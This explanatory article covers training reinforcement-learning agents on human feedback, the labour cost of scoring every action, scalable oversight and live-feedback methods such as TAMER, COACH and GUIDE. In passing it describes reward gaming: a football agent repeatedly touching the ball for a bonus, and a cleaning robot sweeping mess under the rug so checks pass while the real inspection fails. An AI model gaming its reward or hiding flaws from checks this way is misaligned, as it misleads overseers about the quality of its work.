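# Training agents on human judgement when people cannot score every action

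## What is being trained, and what people can tell it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives numerical grades for its actions, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned high grades. Programs have learned Go, Atari games and walking this way, and since 2019 researchers have used the same method to shape the answers of language models. In a video game, the score can serve as the grade. For many other tasks, the grades can only come from a person who judges the work, and people work far more slowly than the program. So anyone who wants to train on human judgement has to decide what to ask people for and how little of it is enough.

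### The training loop

The agent observes its situation and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. One such cycle is a step. The sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task is a trajectory, and the number of steps in the attempt is its horizon, written H. The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each situation. After a batch of attempts the training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

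J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where π stands for the policy and E for the average over chance. Many algorithms also shrink each reward by a discount factor γ for every step the agent has to wait for it, which favours quick successes.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example that can be pictured as a corridor of five squares. The agent can step left or right, and an attempt ends when it reaches either end. Entering the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Suppose the agent starts in the middle and its policy is to choose left or right with equal probability. One trajectory might be right, left, right, right, with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1. The second step moved the agent away from the reward, but it received the same 0 as the first and third steps, which moved the agent closer.

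To tell good steps from bad ones, most algorithms need a further quantity, the advantage: how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in that situation. In symbols,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the total reward expected from situation s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the total expected if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The coin-flipping agent reaches the goal from the three inner squares with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, from left to right, so those are the squares' values. Stepping right from the middle moves the agent from a square with value 1/2 to one with value 3/4, so the advantage of that step, Q(s, a) − V(s), is +1/4. The advantage of stepping left is −1/4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

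Advantage depends on the policy. Once the agent has learned to walk right every time, every inner square is worth 1, and the step right from the middle has an advantage of 0, even though the step itself has not changed. This matters when a person supplies the numbers, because a person's praise also tends to depend on what the agent could already do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about absolute ratings in general.

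*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how language models fit the same scheme with one adjustment. The prompt is the situation, and the complete answer usually counts as a single action with one reward. The horizon is then 1, even if the answer is hundreds of words long. A conversation of several turns has a longer horizon. The trainer therefore partly chooses how finely to divide the work into steps, which determines how many judgements there are to make.

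### Tasks without a written reward

Somebody has to write the rule that turns situations and actions into rewards. The rule for the corridor takes one line, but a walking robot needs a longer one. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a well-known system that adds up terms for tracking, motion, effort, collisions and contact, all of which a simulator can measure easily.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ask what the scoring rule would be for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule can use only the camera pixels, joint angles and forces that the robot's sensors deliver, and it is hard to define "clean" as a function of pixels. The distance between two objects follows from their positions, but cleanliness, as *Physical AI* puts it, needs other evidence. An engineer can write an approximate rule, but training optimises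 the agent's behaviour for that rule, so the agent ends up scoring well and leaving the person dissatisfied.

Even with a perfect detector of clean tables, the reward would be 0 for almost every step, and an untrained arm moving at random would almost never receive anything else. The usual remedy is to add hints, which are small rewards for progress, but hints cause problems of their own. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A safe form of hint assigns each situation s a potential Φ(s) and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, so that (ignoring discounting) moving back and forth gives no net reward. But the engineer still has to write Φ, and scoring how close a half-cleared table is to a clean one brings back the original difficulty.

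Success at some goals also can't be judged from a single moment. Murphy gives the example of an agent in Minecraft told to shear a sheep for its wool. One frame, or even one transition between frames, may not show whether the agent did it. A person or a formula has to judge a longer stretch of behaviour instead.

Written rewards now cover considerably more tasks than they did until recently, because language models can write the reward code. Eureka, for example, proposes candidate reward functions, trains an agent on each, keeps the best and revises them based on the results. On standard walking and handling tasks, such methods match or beat rewards designed by experts, according to *RDA* (2026), though hand-written rewards remain slow to tune and become impractical as tasks grow longer. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent built a camera-based detector that checks whether a zip tie is fastened.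 People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the detector had to be. The coding agent did the rest, including getting the response time down to 150 milliseconds. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) classifies 114 methods for evaluating robots with large pretrained models.

The zip tie task still relies on human judgement, but it needs only a few minutes of examples because a zip tie is either fastened or not, whereas a scrambled egg has no such threshold. Lambert describes a similar division within the training of a single language model, where automatic checks supply the reward for answers that can be verified, as in mathematics, and human preferences govern style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

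### What a person can supply

A person who can't write a reward function may still know a lot about the task. Researchers have tried many ways to give an agent that knowledge, and most of the work uses five of them. The middle column of the table below gives an imagined example of each for the egg task. From here on, a label means one human judgement used for training, such as a score, a comparison or a corrected action.

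| What the person gives | For the egg | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A score for an action | Presses "good" as the robot lowers the heat | Recognise a good action as it happens, and keep to a steady scale |
| A demonstration | Steers the robot's arm through the whole job | Perform the task, with the agent's body or controls |
| A correction | Shows the right move when the robot tips the pan | Know the right action in situations that the agent got itself into |
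| A comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better one | Recognise which of two pieces of behaviour is better |
| A verdict on the result | Looks at the finished egg and passes or fails it | Recognise good finished work, without following how it came about |

Demonstrations and corrections require someone who can do the task, or at least its next step, while the other three require only someone who can recognise good work. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks that many people can judge but nobody can easily demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A correction takes less than a full demonstration, but the expert does not choose which situations come up, and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that experts cannot provide a correction in every one. The same survey recommends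 comparisons for people who lack expertise in the task.

Recognising good work is easier than producing it, but it still takes effort, and how much depends on the form of the question. To score actions one at a time, a person has to keep a consistent scale in mind from one action to the next. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer comparisons, where the second clip serves as a reference point. But each comparison conveys little information. They describe a similar trade-off in how much behaviour to show at once. Labels on single steps are the easiest for an algorithm to learn from but the most tedious for people to give. A label on a whole attempt lets the person judge each step in context, but the algorithm then has to work out which steps deserved the credit. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds another criterion, whether the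 form of feedback lets people express what they mean, which it proposes to assess by asking them.

One can also ask how much each channel could reveal in principle. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the unknown reward as a list of weights w on measurable features of a trajectory, with Φ(ξ) now standing for the features of trajectory ξ. If a person demonstrates ξ* and the demonstration is optimal, then

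w · (Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

for every alternative ξ′ that starts from the same situation. Each such inequality rules out some candidate weights. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones and two with different starting points, so they can supply every inequality that demonstrations supply and others besides. The paper proves that they leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do, and less than corrections do.

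This makes intuitive sense for the egg. No number of perfect demonstrations will show whether burnt is worse than raw, but one comparison between two ruined eggs will. However, the theorem concerns what can be learned from enough comparisons, while a trainer with a budget cares about how much information arrives per minute. By that measure, demonstrations may well be more informative, because a single demonstration implies that it is better than every alternative from its starting point, while a single comparison yields one inequality. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it is common to combine the two, starting with demonstrations (even poor ones) and then refining the result with judgements that are easier to collect.

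### Where the question comes from

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in a general form. An agent produces a trajectory, and a procedure turns it into a reward between 0 and 1. The procedure may consult an overseer who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. Christiano asked what procedure would make good behaviour the agent's best strategy. He saw three basic approaches, and most methods in use today derive from one of them.

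In direct supervision, the overseer evaluates what the agent did by scoring it, giving a verdict on it, or comparing two attempts, and the agent trains to get better evaluations. Christiano worried that the overseer might know less about the action than the agent does. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture and the agent alters an existing one. The agent needs to see only that picture, but the overseer might have to check every picture that exists to detect the copying, so even an overseer smarter than the agent can miss it.

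In imitation learning, the overseer does the task and the agent trains to produce similar trajectories. This causes problems when the overseer is more skilful than the agent. Christiano imagines an expert who stacks blocks quickly and whose tower stays up 99 times out of 100. A clumsier agent that stacks at that speed will topple the tower every time. The agent should stack slowly, but it has no slow demonstrations to imitate because the expert never stacks that way.

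Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but uses them to infer the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue, then trains the agent on that reward. The perfect towers cause a different problem here, because they contain no evidence on whether a short stable tower is better than a tall shaky one. Christiano was more concerned that once the inferred reward is a function that scores trajectories, it is itself a direct supervisor, with all the same weaknesses. Unless someone solved that problem, direct supervision seemed more promising to him.

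Christiano's set-up lets the procedure consult the overseer any number of times, and leaves the burden of doing so to be treated separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, gave this research problem a name. The paper sorts accidents with AI systems by their cause. Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective. In other cases the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking someone, but it is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". The paper calls this second problem "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body, and the latter became the usual term.

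"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should aim for roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one will do that after every training attempt. There are quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible, but they go wrong in the cases where care is most needed. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, and sometimes it can only tell rubbish from property by asking around the office, which it can't do all day.

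Amodei and colleagues frame this as a training problem they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or attempts but is judged on all of them. Learning would be very slow if an ordinary algorithm used only the attempts with visible rewards. The goal is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible. Their proposed approaches include training a model to predict the missing rewards and letting the agent ask to see the rewards that would be most useful. For a first experiment, they suggest balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts.

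They also want the agent to learn when it can trust a signal that is easy to collect. It might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts the answer. These predictions fail if a robot sweeps the mess under the rug, because the user looks pleased but the inspection still goes badly. Detailed inspections can become rare, but some must continue so that the robot doesn't benefit from hiding the mess.

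A trainer can reuse a collection of labelled photographs to train many image classifiers, but can't reuse human judgements of an agent's behaviour in the same way. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay, explains why, using a system that answers questions. If people write example answers in advance, the data is reusable, but training then treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless, including good answers in the system's own plain and mechanical style. If people instead judge the answers the system gives, they can reward whatever works, but their judgements apply to that system at that stage of its training. As the system improves, it gives new answers that people must also judge.

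## Estimating the cost of scoring every action

The most literal way to train on human judgement is per-action scoring: a person rates every action that the agent takes during training, and those ratings serve as the rewards. The labour for a planned run depends on the number of steps N and the seconds t that one judgement takes:

hours = N × t / 3,600.

At 4 seconds each, a person makes 900 judgements an hour. The table applies the formula to runs of three lengths and to a set of 5,500 comparisons, each at three judging speeds. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

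| Judgements | At 1 second | At 4 seconds | At 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 comparisons | 1.5 hours | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| 10,000 steps | 3 hours | 11 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 million steps | 278 hours | 1,111 hours | 2,778 hours |
| 50 million steps | 13,900 hours (7 working years) | 55,600 hours (28 working years) | 138,900 hours (69 working years) |

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games for 50 million steps each and asked people for 5,500 comparisons of short clips per game. A reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements, then scored the steps. Scoring every step by hand would have taken people about 9,000 times as long as making the comparisons.

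### Varying the assumptions

The 4 seconds also come from that experiment, in which contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. Judging a single action may not be much quicker, because the experimenters found that comparing single frames saved hardly any time. People needed a while to work out what was going on. Somebody who follows the game continuously would already know, and could perhaps judge one action a second, but scoring the longest run would still take 7 working years.

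Even if judging took no time, a person would need 926 hours to watch 50 million steps at normal speed, because the Atari agents act 15 times per second of play. Nobody can make 15 separate judgements a second, so a trainer who scores live presses a button occasionally, and the algorithm has to estimate which of the preceding steps the trainer was judging.

Scoring only a sample of the steps reduces the work in proportion. Scoring one step in 100 still takes 500,000 judgements, or 556 hours, and the algorithm then has to fill in the other 99%. Even very sparse marking can take a lot of work. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents that follow a person's instructions in a simulated 3D world. Raters browsed recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or slipped back,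 about 14 marks per five-minute episode. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,400 hours of recordings. Watching them all at normal speed would take one person 15 working years, although the interface let raters skim. The team still needed a reward model for the time between marks.

Language models need fewer judgements, because a whole answer can count as one action, but each judgement takes longer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind training algorithm that samples 32 answers for every comparison it requests. Over 20,000 comparisons, it samples 640,000 answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) bases its estimate of the cost of human comparisons on 304 words per example, which takes most people over a minute to read. If scoring one answer takes a minute, scoring all 640,000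 would take about 10,700 hours, or more than five working years.

### Costs that the multiplication misses

Twenty-eight people could score the 50 million steps in a year, but the simulator produces them in about a day because it runs sixteen copies of the game in parallel and faster than normal speed. At almost 580 steps a second and 4 seconds per judgement, keeping up would take about 2,300 people working at the same time, day and night. If the simulator instead paused until the 28 people had scored each step, the run would take a year, and so would each rerun with a changed setting.

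The labels also lose value as the agent learns. If a trainer scores actions by how much they improve on the agent's usual play, the scores go out of date just as the advantages in the corridor did. An absolute scale avoids that problem, but the improved agent still gets into situations that the old scores don't cover. The Arbital essay on efficient feedback adds that different algorithms affect their surroundings in different ways. For example, people may ask a question-answering system for clarification in ways they would never ask another person, or spell out the errors it keeps making. Nobody can collect judgements on those exchanges before the system exists.

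The essay also notes that a trainer who wants to become stricter as the system improves must keep adjusting the scores, whereas a comparison between two current answers can keep the same form throughout. Christiano and colleagues dealt with outdated labels by collecting comparisons throughout training and using only the latest 3,000.

Asghari and colleagues measured how much it helps to collect comparisons on a model's latest answers. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model in several ways and tested how often its answers beat those of the starting version. One method collected all its comparisons on the starting version's answers. Another updated the model after every 64 comparisons and collected the next batch on its latest answers, choosing pairs whose winner was most uncertain. The second method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the first achieved with 200,000.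 Part of that tenfold reduction comes from the choice of pairs, but a version that picked pairs of fresh answers at random also did much better than the one with old labels. In all these tests, a larger reward model judged the answers in place of people, so the reduction with paid raters could differ.

Companies that buy judgements have to plan for the same problem. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer wants raters to compare answers from its current family of models, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, it has to book raters weeks ahead and can't easily postpone them if the model is late. Labels that arrive before the training software is ready become outdated. Lambert thinks companies have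 probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used to train a final model.

Old comparisons can still teach a model what people generally like in an answer. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three small language models on published datasets of human comparisons between other systems' answers. With 10,000 comparisons from one of these datasets, all three models became much more helpful. Scores for single actions in a game are harder to reuse because they concern the particular situations that one agent's actions led to.

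Reinforcement learning gives different results from different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance events in a run), so researchers normally average over several runs. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs when a program gave the feedback, but made only one run per task when people gave it. If people scored every action, running five seeds at each of four settings would raise the scoring time from 28 working years to 556.

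This is one reason so much research on human feedback uses simulated humans. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback in ten environments. For each environment they built five datasets of 10,000 stretches of behaviour. Ratings, just one of the six kinds, would have required 500,000 human judgements, or 556 hours at 4 seconds each. They derived the feedback from the known reward function instead. This makes a study feasible and repeatable, but it is unclear how well the results apply to feedback from people.

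### Labour against computing

In a 2017 footnote, Christiano and colleagues compared the costs of computing and labelling. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics card and cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little benefit in reducing the number of labels further. At the same wage, scoring all 50 million steps would have cost about $400,000.

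Much of the work now advertised pays far more than the minimum wage. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* reported a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 for mathematics and science. Rates for law, medicine and finance vary widely between platforms, with one advertising a median of $300 to US residents and another $24. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

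Average pay depends on which workers are counted. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, puts its average contracted rate for experts at $90 an hour, up slightly from the $86 that Fortune (2026) reported in January. But Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, gives an average of only $31 for AI trainers in general. Customers also pay roughly one and a half times the wage, since 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to contractors, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

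The next table redoes the 2017 sum at several wages, before any such markup and still at 4 seconds per judgement.

| Hourly wage | 5,500 comparisons | 50 million scores |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (US minimum wage in 2017) | $44 | $403,000 |
| $50 (median advertised rate, December 2026) | $306 | $2.8 million |
| $90 (median for mathematics and science) | $550 | $5 million |
| $400 (civil rights attorney) | $2,444 | $22 million |

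At $50 an hour, even the comparisons cost twelve times as much as the $25 of computing, so reducing the number of labels matters again. Tasks that need a lawyer's judgement, unlike Atari games, require higher wages and also more time per label, because nobody can assess a step in a legal argument in 4 seconds.

Using a price per judgement avoids having to guess how long each one takes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human comparison cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's rates per 50 words. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, based on a 2022 project in which crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples, so the two figures don't show that prices doubled. At $1.30 each, the 20,000 comparisons in the Google DeepMind experiment would have cost $26,000 if people had made them. Small budgets may buy too few comparisons to be useful. Banerjee and colleagues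 found that $1,000, enough for 769 human comparisons, left their models barely more helpful than before training. Human labels became competitive with machine-made ones, which cost about a cent each, only when the budget reached $13,000.

Expert work can cost a hundred times as much per item. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang looked at SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 high-quality annotations, which they value at about $60,000, or 167 times as much. The $100 per annotation is their own estimate, but even at $10 each, the annotations would cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

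For the industry as a whole, they estimate that spending on labelling in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of computing for the leading models released that year. That ratio probably overstates labour's share, because the labelling figure is the revenue of the major labelling companies, while the computing figure covers only the final training runs of selected models and excludes earlier experiments and hardware purchases.

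### When scoring every action is affordable

The formula can also convert a budget into a number of steps. At $50 an hour plus the agency's share, a buyer pays about $75, so $5,000 buys 67 hours, or 60,000 scores at 4 seconds each. Scoring every action is therefore an option if the agent can learn the task in tens of thousands of steps.

Some agents can learn from few enough scores that a person could provide them all. If an agent observes only a few numbers and chooses among a few moves, as when it balances a pole on a cart, it can apply what it learns from each score to many similar situations, so it needs few scores. Christiano and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss earlier work. Methods that learn only while a trainer is giving feedback seemed infeasible to them for Atari, where a good policy takes thousands of hours of experience. TAMER, an earlier method that learns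 a reward function from a trainer's live scores, worked in much simpler settings where the agent could learn relatively quickly.

Physical robots are another favourable case. A real arm can't run forty times faster than normal, as a simulator can. If it makes one decision every 4 seconds, a person can score each decision as it happens, and 10,000 decisions take 11 hours. Often someone has to stand by anyway to put objects back and stop the arm before it breaks something. Many robot controllers issue commands several times a second, too fast for anyone to score individually, but the trainer can treat a longer sequence, such as "grasp the cup", as one action. A buyer who wants one working robot also doesn't need to repeat the training with five seeds, as a researcher comparing methods would.

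It is worth timing a few people on a hundred real judgements from the task before committing to a budget, because a guess at the seconds per judgement can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The number of steps is easier to estimate and is usually known in advance to within a factor of two or three.

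## Scoring actions live

When an agent can learn a task within minutes, a person can watch and score it the whole time. The best-known method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). A trainer signals approval or disapproval, for example with two buttons, while a model learns to predict these signals. The agent acts on the predictions, so the trainer doesn't have to score every action.

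### How TAMER works

The agent repeats this loop at every step:

1. It adds up the presses since the previous step, with "good" counting as +1 and "bad" as −1. The sum is h.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with the model's prediction for the action it just took, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new situation s and computes a prediction Ĥ(s, a) for each available action a.
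4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the agent stands in the middle of the five-square corridor and the model predicts 0 for both directions. The agent steps left and the trainer presses "bad". The error is −1, and if each update removes a fifth of it, the prediction for stepping left drops to −0.2. The next time the agent is in the middle, it steps right. Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest prediction explores enough for many tasks, because the trainer keeps pressing "bad" until a different action has the highest prediction. This strategy fails when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

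A trainer who praises a step to the right has already considered where the step leads, so a TAMER agent only needs to predict the trainer's feedback. It doesn't add up future rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Predicting feedback is a supervised learning problem, and the agent needs far fewer attempts than it would if it had to work out from a reward at the end which steps had helped.

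TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback (h = 0), since the trainer may be distracted or may have left because the agent already does well. But silence can also carry information, and *Learning Something from Nothing* proposes a probabilistic model of feedback that includes it.

The first demonstration was in Tetris. With a trainer's help, the agent in Knox and Stone's *TAMER* cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned alone. According to a later study of trainers, Knox, Glass and colleagues' *How humans teach agents*, each action was the placement of a whole piece, which the model represented with 46 features of the resulting board. The trainer could score each placement while the next piece was falling, so it was always clear which action a press referred to.

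### Presses that arrive late

People usually press the feedback button about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to score, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). Most games and robots move faster than that.

TAMER therefore spreads each press over the recent past. The designer assumes a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay. If a step lasted from time t₁ to t₂ and the press came at time T, the step's weight is the probability that the press was meant for it:

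w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = T − t₂ to t = T − t₁.

Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), treats every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds from an action to the trainer's button press as equally likely. At 20 steps a second, one press applies to about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 1.3%. The model learns by reducing w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)² for each step, where w is the weight, Ĥ(s, a) is the feedback it predicts for action a in state s, and h is the feedback the trainer gave. The trainer wasn't reacting to most of those 76 steps, but the unrelated steps vary from press to press, while the action the trainer objects to recurs in the window.

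This averaging can fail when opposite actions follow each other closely. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran Deep TAMER in Minecraft, where the agent could turn left, turn right or walk forward. The windows of successive presses overlapped, so praise and blame for the two turns got mixed up, and the agent turned back and forth. This happened even though the experimenters had slowed the game to a fifth of normal speed to give trainers time to react.

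### COACH and fading praise

TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same score throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Participants scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog cut through the green squares for one group, took a detour around them for another, and took the shortest permitted route for a third. In the third round, the dog took the detour for every group.

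The dog's first step in that round was the same in all three groups. People whose dog had been crossing the green squares gave it an average score of +9.8, those whose dog had already been taking the detour gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had known the shortest route gave it −10.8. All three groups had watched the same number of rounds, so tiredness can't explain the difference. People were judging the step against what they had come to expect of the dog.

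The advantage, Q − V, behaves similarly. The next table uses made-up values of 0 for crossing the green squares, 6 for the detour and 10 for the shortest route.

| What the dog usually does | Value V of its habit | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the green squares | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the detour | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the detour or the shortest route, half the time each | 8 | −2 | +2 |
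| Takes the shortest route | 10 | −4 | 0 |

As in the corridor, the advantage of the best choice shrinks to 0 once the dog has learned it. The detour would earn praise at first and blame later. The participants fit this pattern only roughly, since they punished the dog that merely repeated its detour, even though the table gives that case a 0. Their scores also varied widely within each group.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this result, treats each press f as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to change the policy directly:

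Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, and α for the size of each update. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s, so a positive press makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. When the trainer presses nothing, the policy stays the same, so the trainer can stop praising what the agent has learned. If the presses equalled the advantages, the procedure would be guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, but real trainers have to guess the agent's policy from watching it.

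A TAMER agent can unlearn a correct action when its trainer praises it less over time. Suppose that, after a burst of "good" presses, its model predicts 4 for standing still and 3 for driving forward. The agent correctly stands still, and the trainer presses "good" once. The update lowers the prediction toward 1. If it removes half the error, the prediction falls to 2.5, and the agent drives forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Under COACH, the same press would have made the agent more likely to stand still.

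The TurtleBot also learned five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simplest but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH had to account for the trainer's delay as well. It credited each button press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, with the credit fading over the actions before that. For an ordinary press, the credit halved about every half second. A special +4 button spread it over several minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence. One co-author did all the training, so the results don't show how well newcomers would do.

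Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. In separate tasks, their Minecraft agent learned to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 presses. The trainers were again authors. They pressed less often as the agent improved, which the theory predicts. The agent sometimes forgot part of its patrol and cut across the room, but it usually recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER's forgetting was irreversible in some trials.

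### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Deep TAMER's best-known result is on the Atari game Bowling. Warnell and colleagues had nine people play two games, practise giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then train a new agent for 15 minutes. They gave feedback about once every 25 steps, or on the order of 1,000 times in a session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and reached only 35 to 70 of the possible 270 points after days of training.

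Bowling was easy to teach, partly because the player has only four actions (up, down, bowl and do nothing) and can steer each ball only once. The game gives its score only after the ball has reached the pins. This delay makes learning hard for an unaided agent, but a trainer who understands bowling can see within seconds whether a ball is going well.

The trainers also didn't have to teach the agent to process images, because Warnell and colleagues had already trained that part of the network on frames from random play. It compressed the 51,200 pixel values of two game screens to 100 numbers, so the trainers' presses were only needed to train a small network that took those numbers as input. The algorithm stored every press and reused it many times. Five other people trained an agent with the original TAMER, which used a simple linear model on the raw pixels, and it failed.

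### Studies with fifty trainers

Deep TAMER's results came from nine trainers on one easy game, so it is unclear how well the method works on other tasks. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had 50 people train agents on three games in *CREW*, a platform for studying people and AI agents together. Each person had 5 minutes for a modified Bowling, 10 for Find Treasure and 10 for Hide-and-Seek. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze that it sees only as it explores, and in Hide-and-Seek it has to catch an opponent who flees through the maze. The researchers used a version of Deep TAMER that can handle continuous actions, such as a position on the map.

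Deep TAMER's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared as the games got harder. With the 15 trainers who scored highest on cognitive tests, it beat the standard algorithms by about 10 points in Bowling. It also learned faster in Find Treasure, but in Hide-and-Seek it did no better than algorithms that used only the game's sparse reward. The results for all 50 trainers followed a similar pattern.

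In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the trainer hovers a mouse over a scale to give a graded score at every step, instead of pressing buttons. GUIDE shifts the scores back by a fixed delay, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays by trying it themselves. GUIDE also changed how the agent uses the scores, by adding each one to the game's own reward and training an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the sum.

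The experiment again had 50 participants and the same three games. In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly. In the two maze games, after 10 minutes of feedback, GUIDE's success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same algorithm without a trainer. GUIDE also reached the unaided algorithm's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. Part of its lead over Deep TAMER may come from the game's reward, which GUIDE used and Deep TAMER did not.

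GUIDE can also keep training the agent after the trainer leaves. During the 10 minutes of feedback, a second network learns to predict the trainer's score from the situation and action, with one attempt in five held back to check that it isn't just memorising. The network then supplies the scores for another 10 minutes of training. Zhang and colleagues show that its scores look sensible on attempts it hadn't seen, but a comparison with agents that continued without it would be stronger evidence.

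In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tried to build a better stand-in from the feedback already collected for GUIDE, with no further human time. They suspected that a trainer's scores drift over a session but stay fairly consistent over a few seconds. Their method therefore compares every pair of scores within a 5-second window of 10 consecutive clips, which gives 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score is preferred, but a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. A reward model trained on these comparisons then replaces GUIDE's stand-in for up to 50 more minutes of training.

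This method beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, but fell slightly below it in Find Treasure with all 50. A second version, which did better overall, builds a reward model for each trainer, has all 50 models vote on every pair of clips, and trains a final model on the share of votes. In both maze games, its agents outperformed even those trained with a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. Pooling everyone's data instead of voting worked better in Bowling but worse in the mazes. Voting takes more human time. Each GUIDE agent needed 10 minutes from one person, while voting used 500 minutes of feedback for each maze game.

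### The habits of human scorers

Designers can correct for both delay and fading praise if they know to expect them. An agent that hesitates between opposite actions may have a delay window that is too wide or badly placed. An agent that loses a skill just after mild praise for it is probably treating the praise as a fixed target, and an algorithm like COACH should help.

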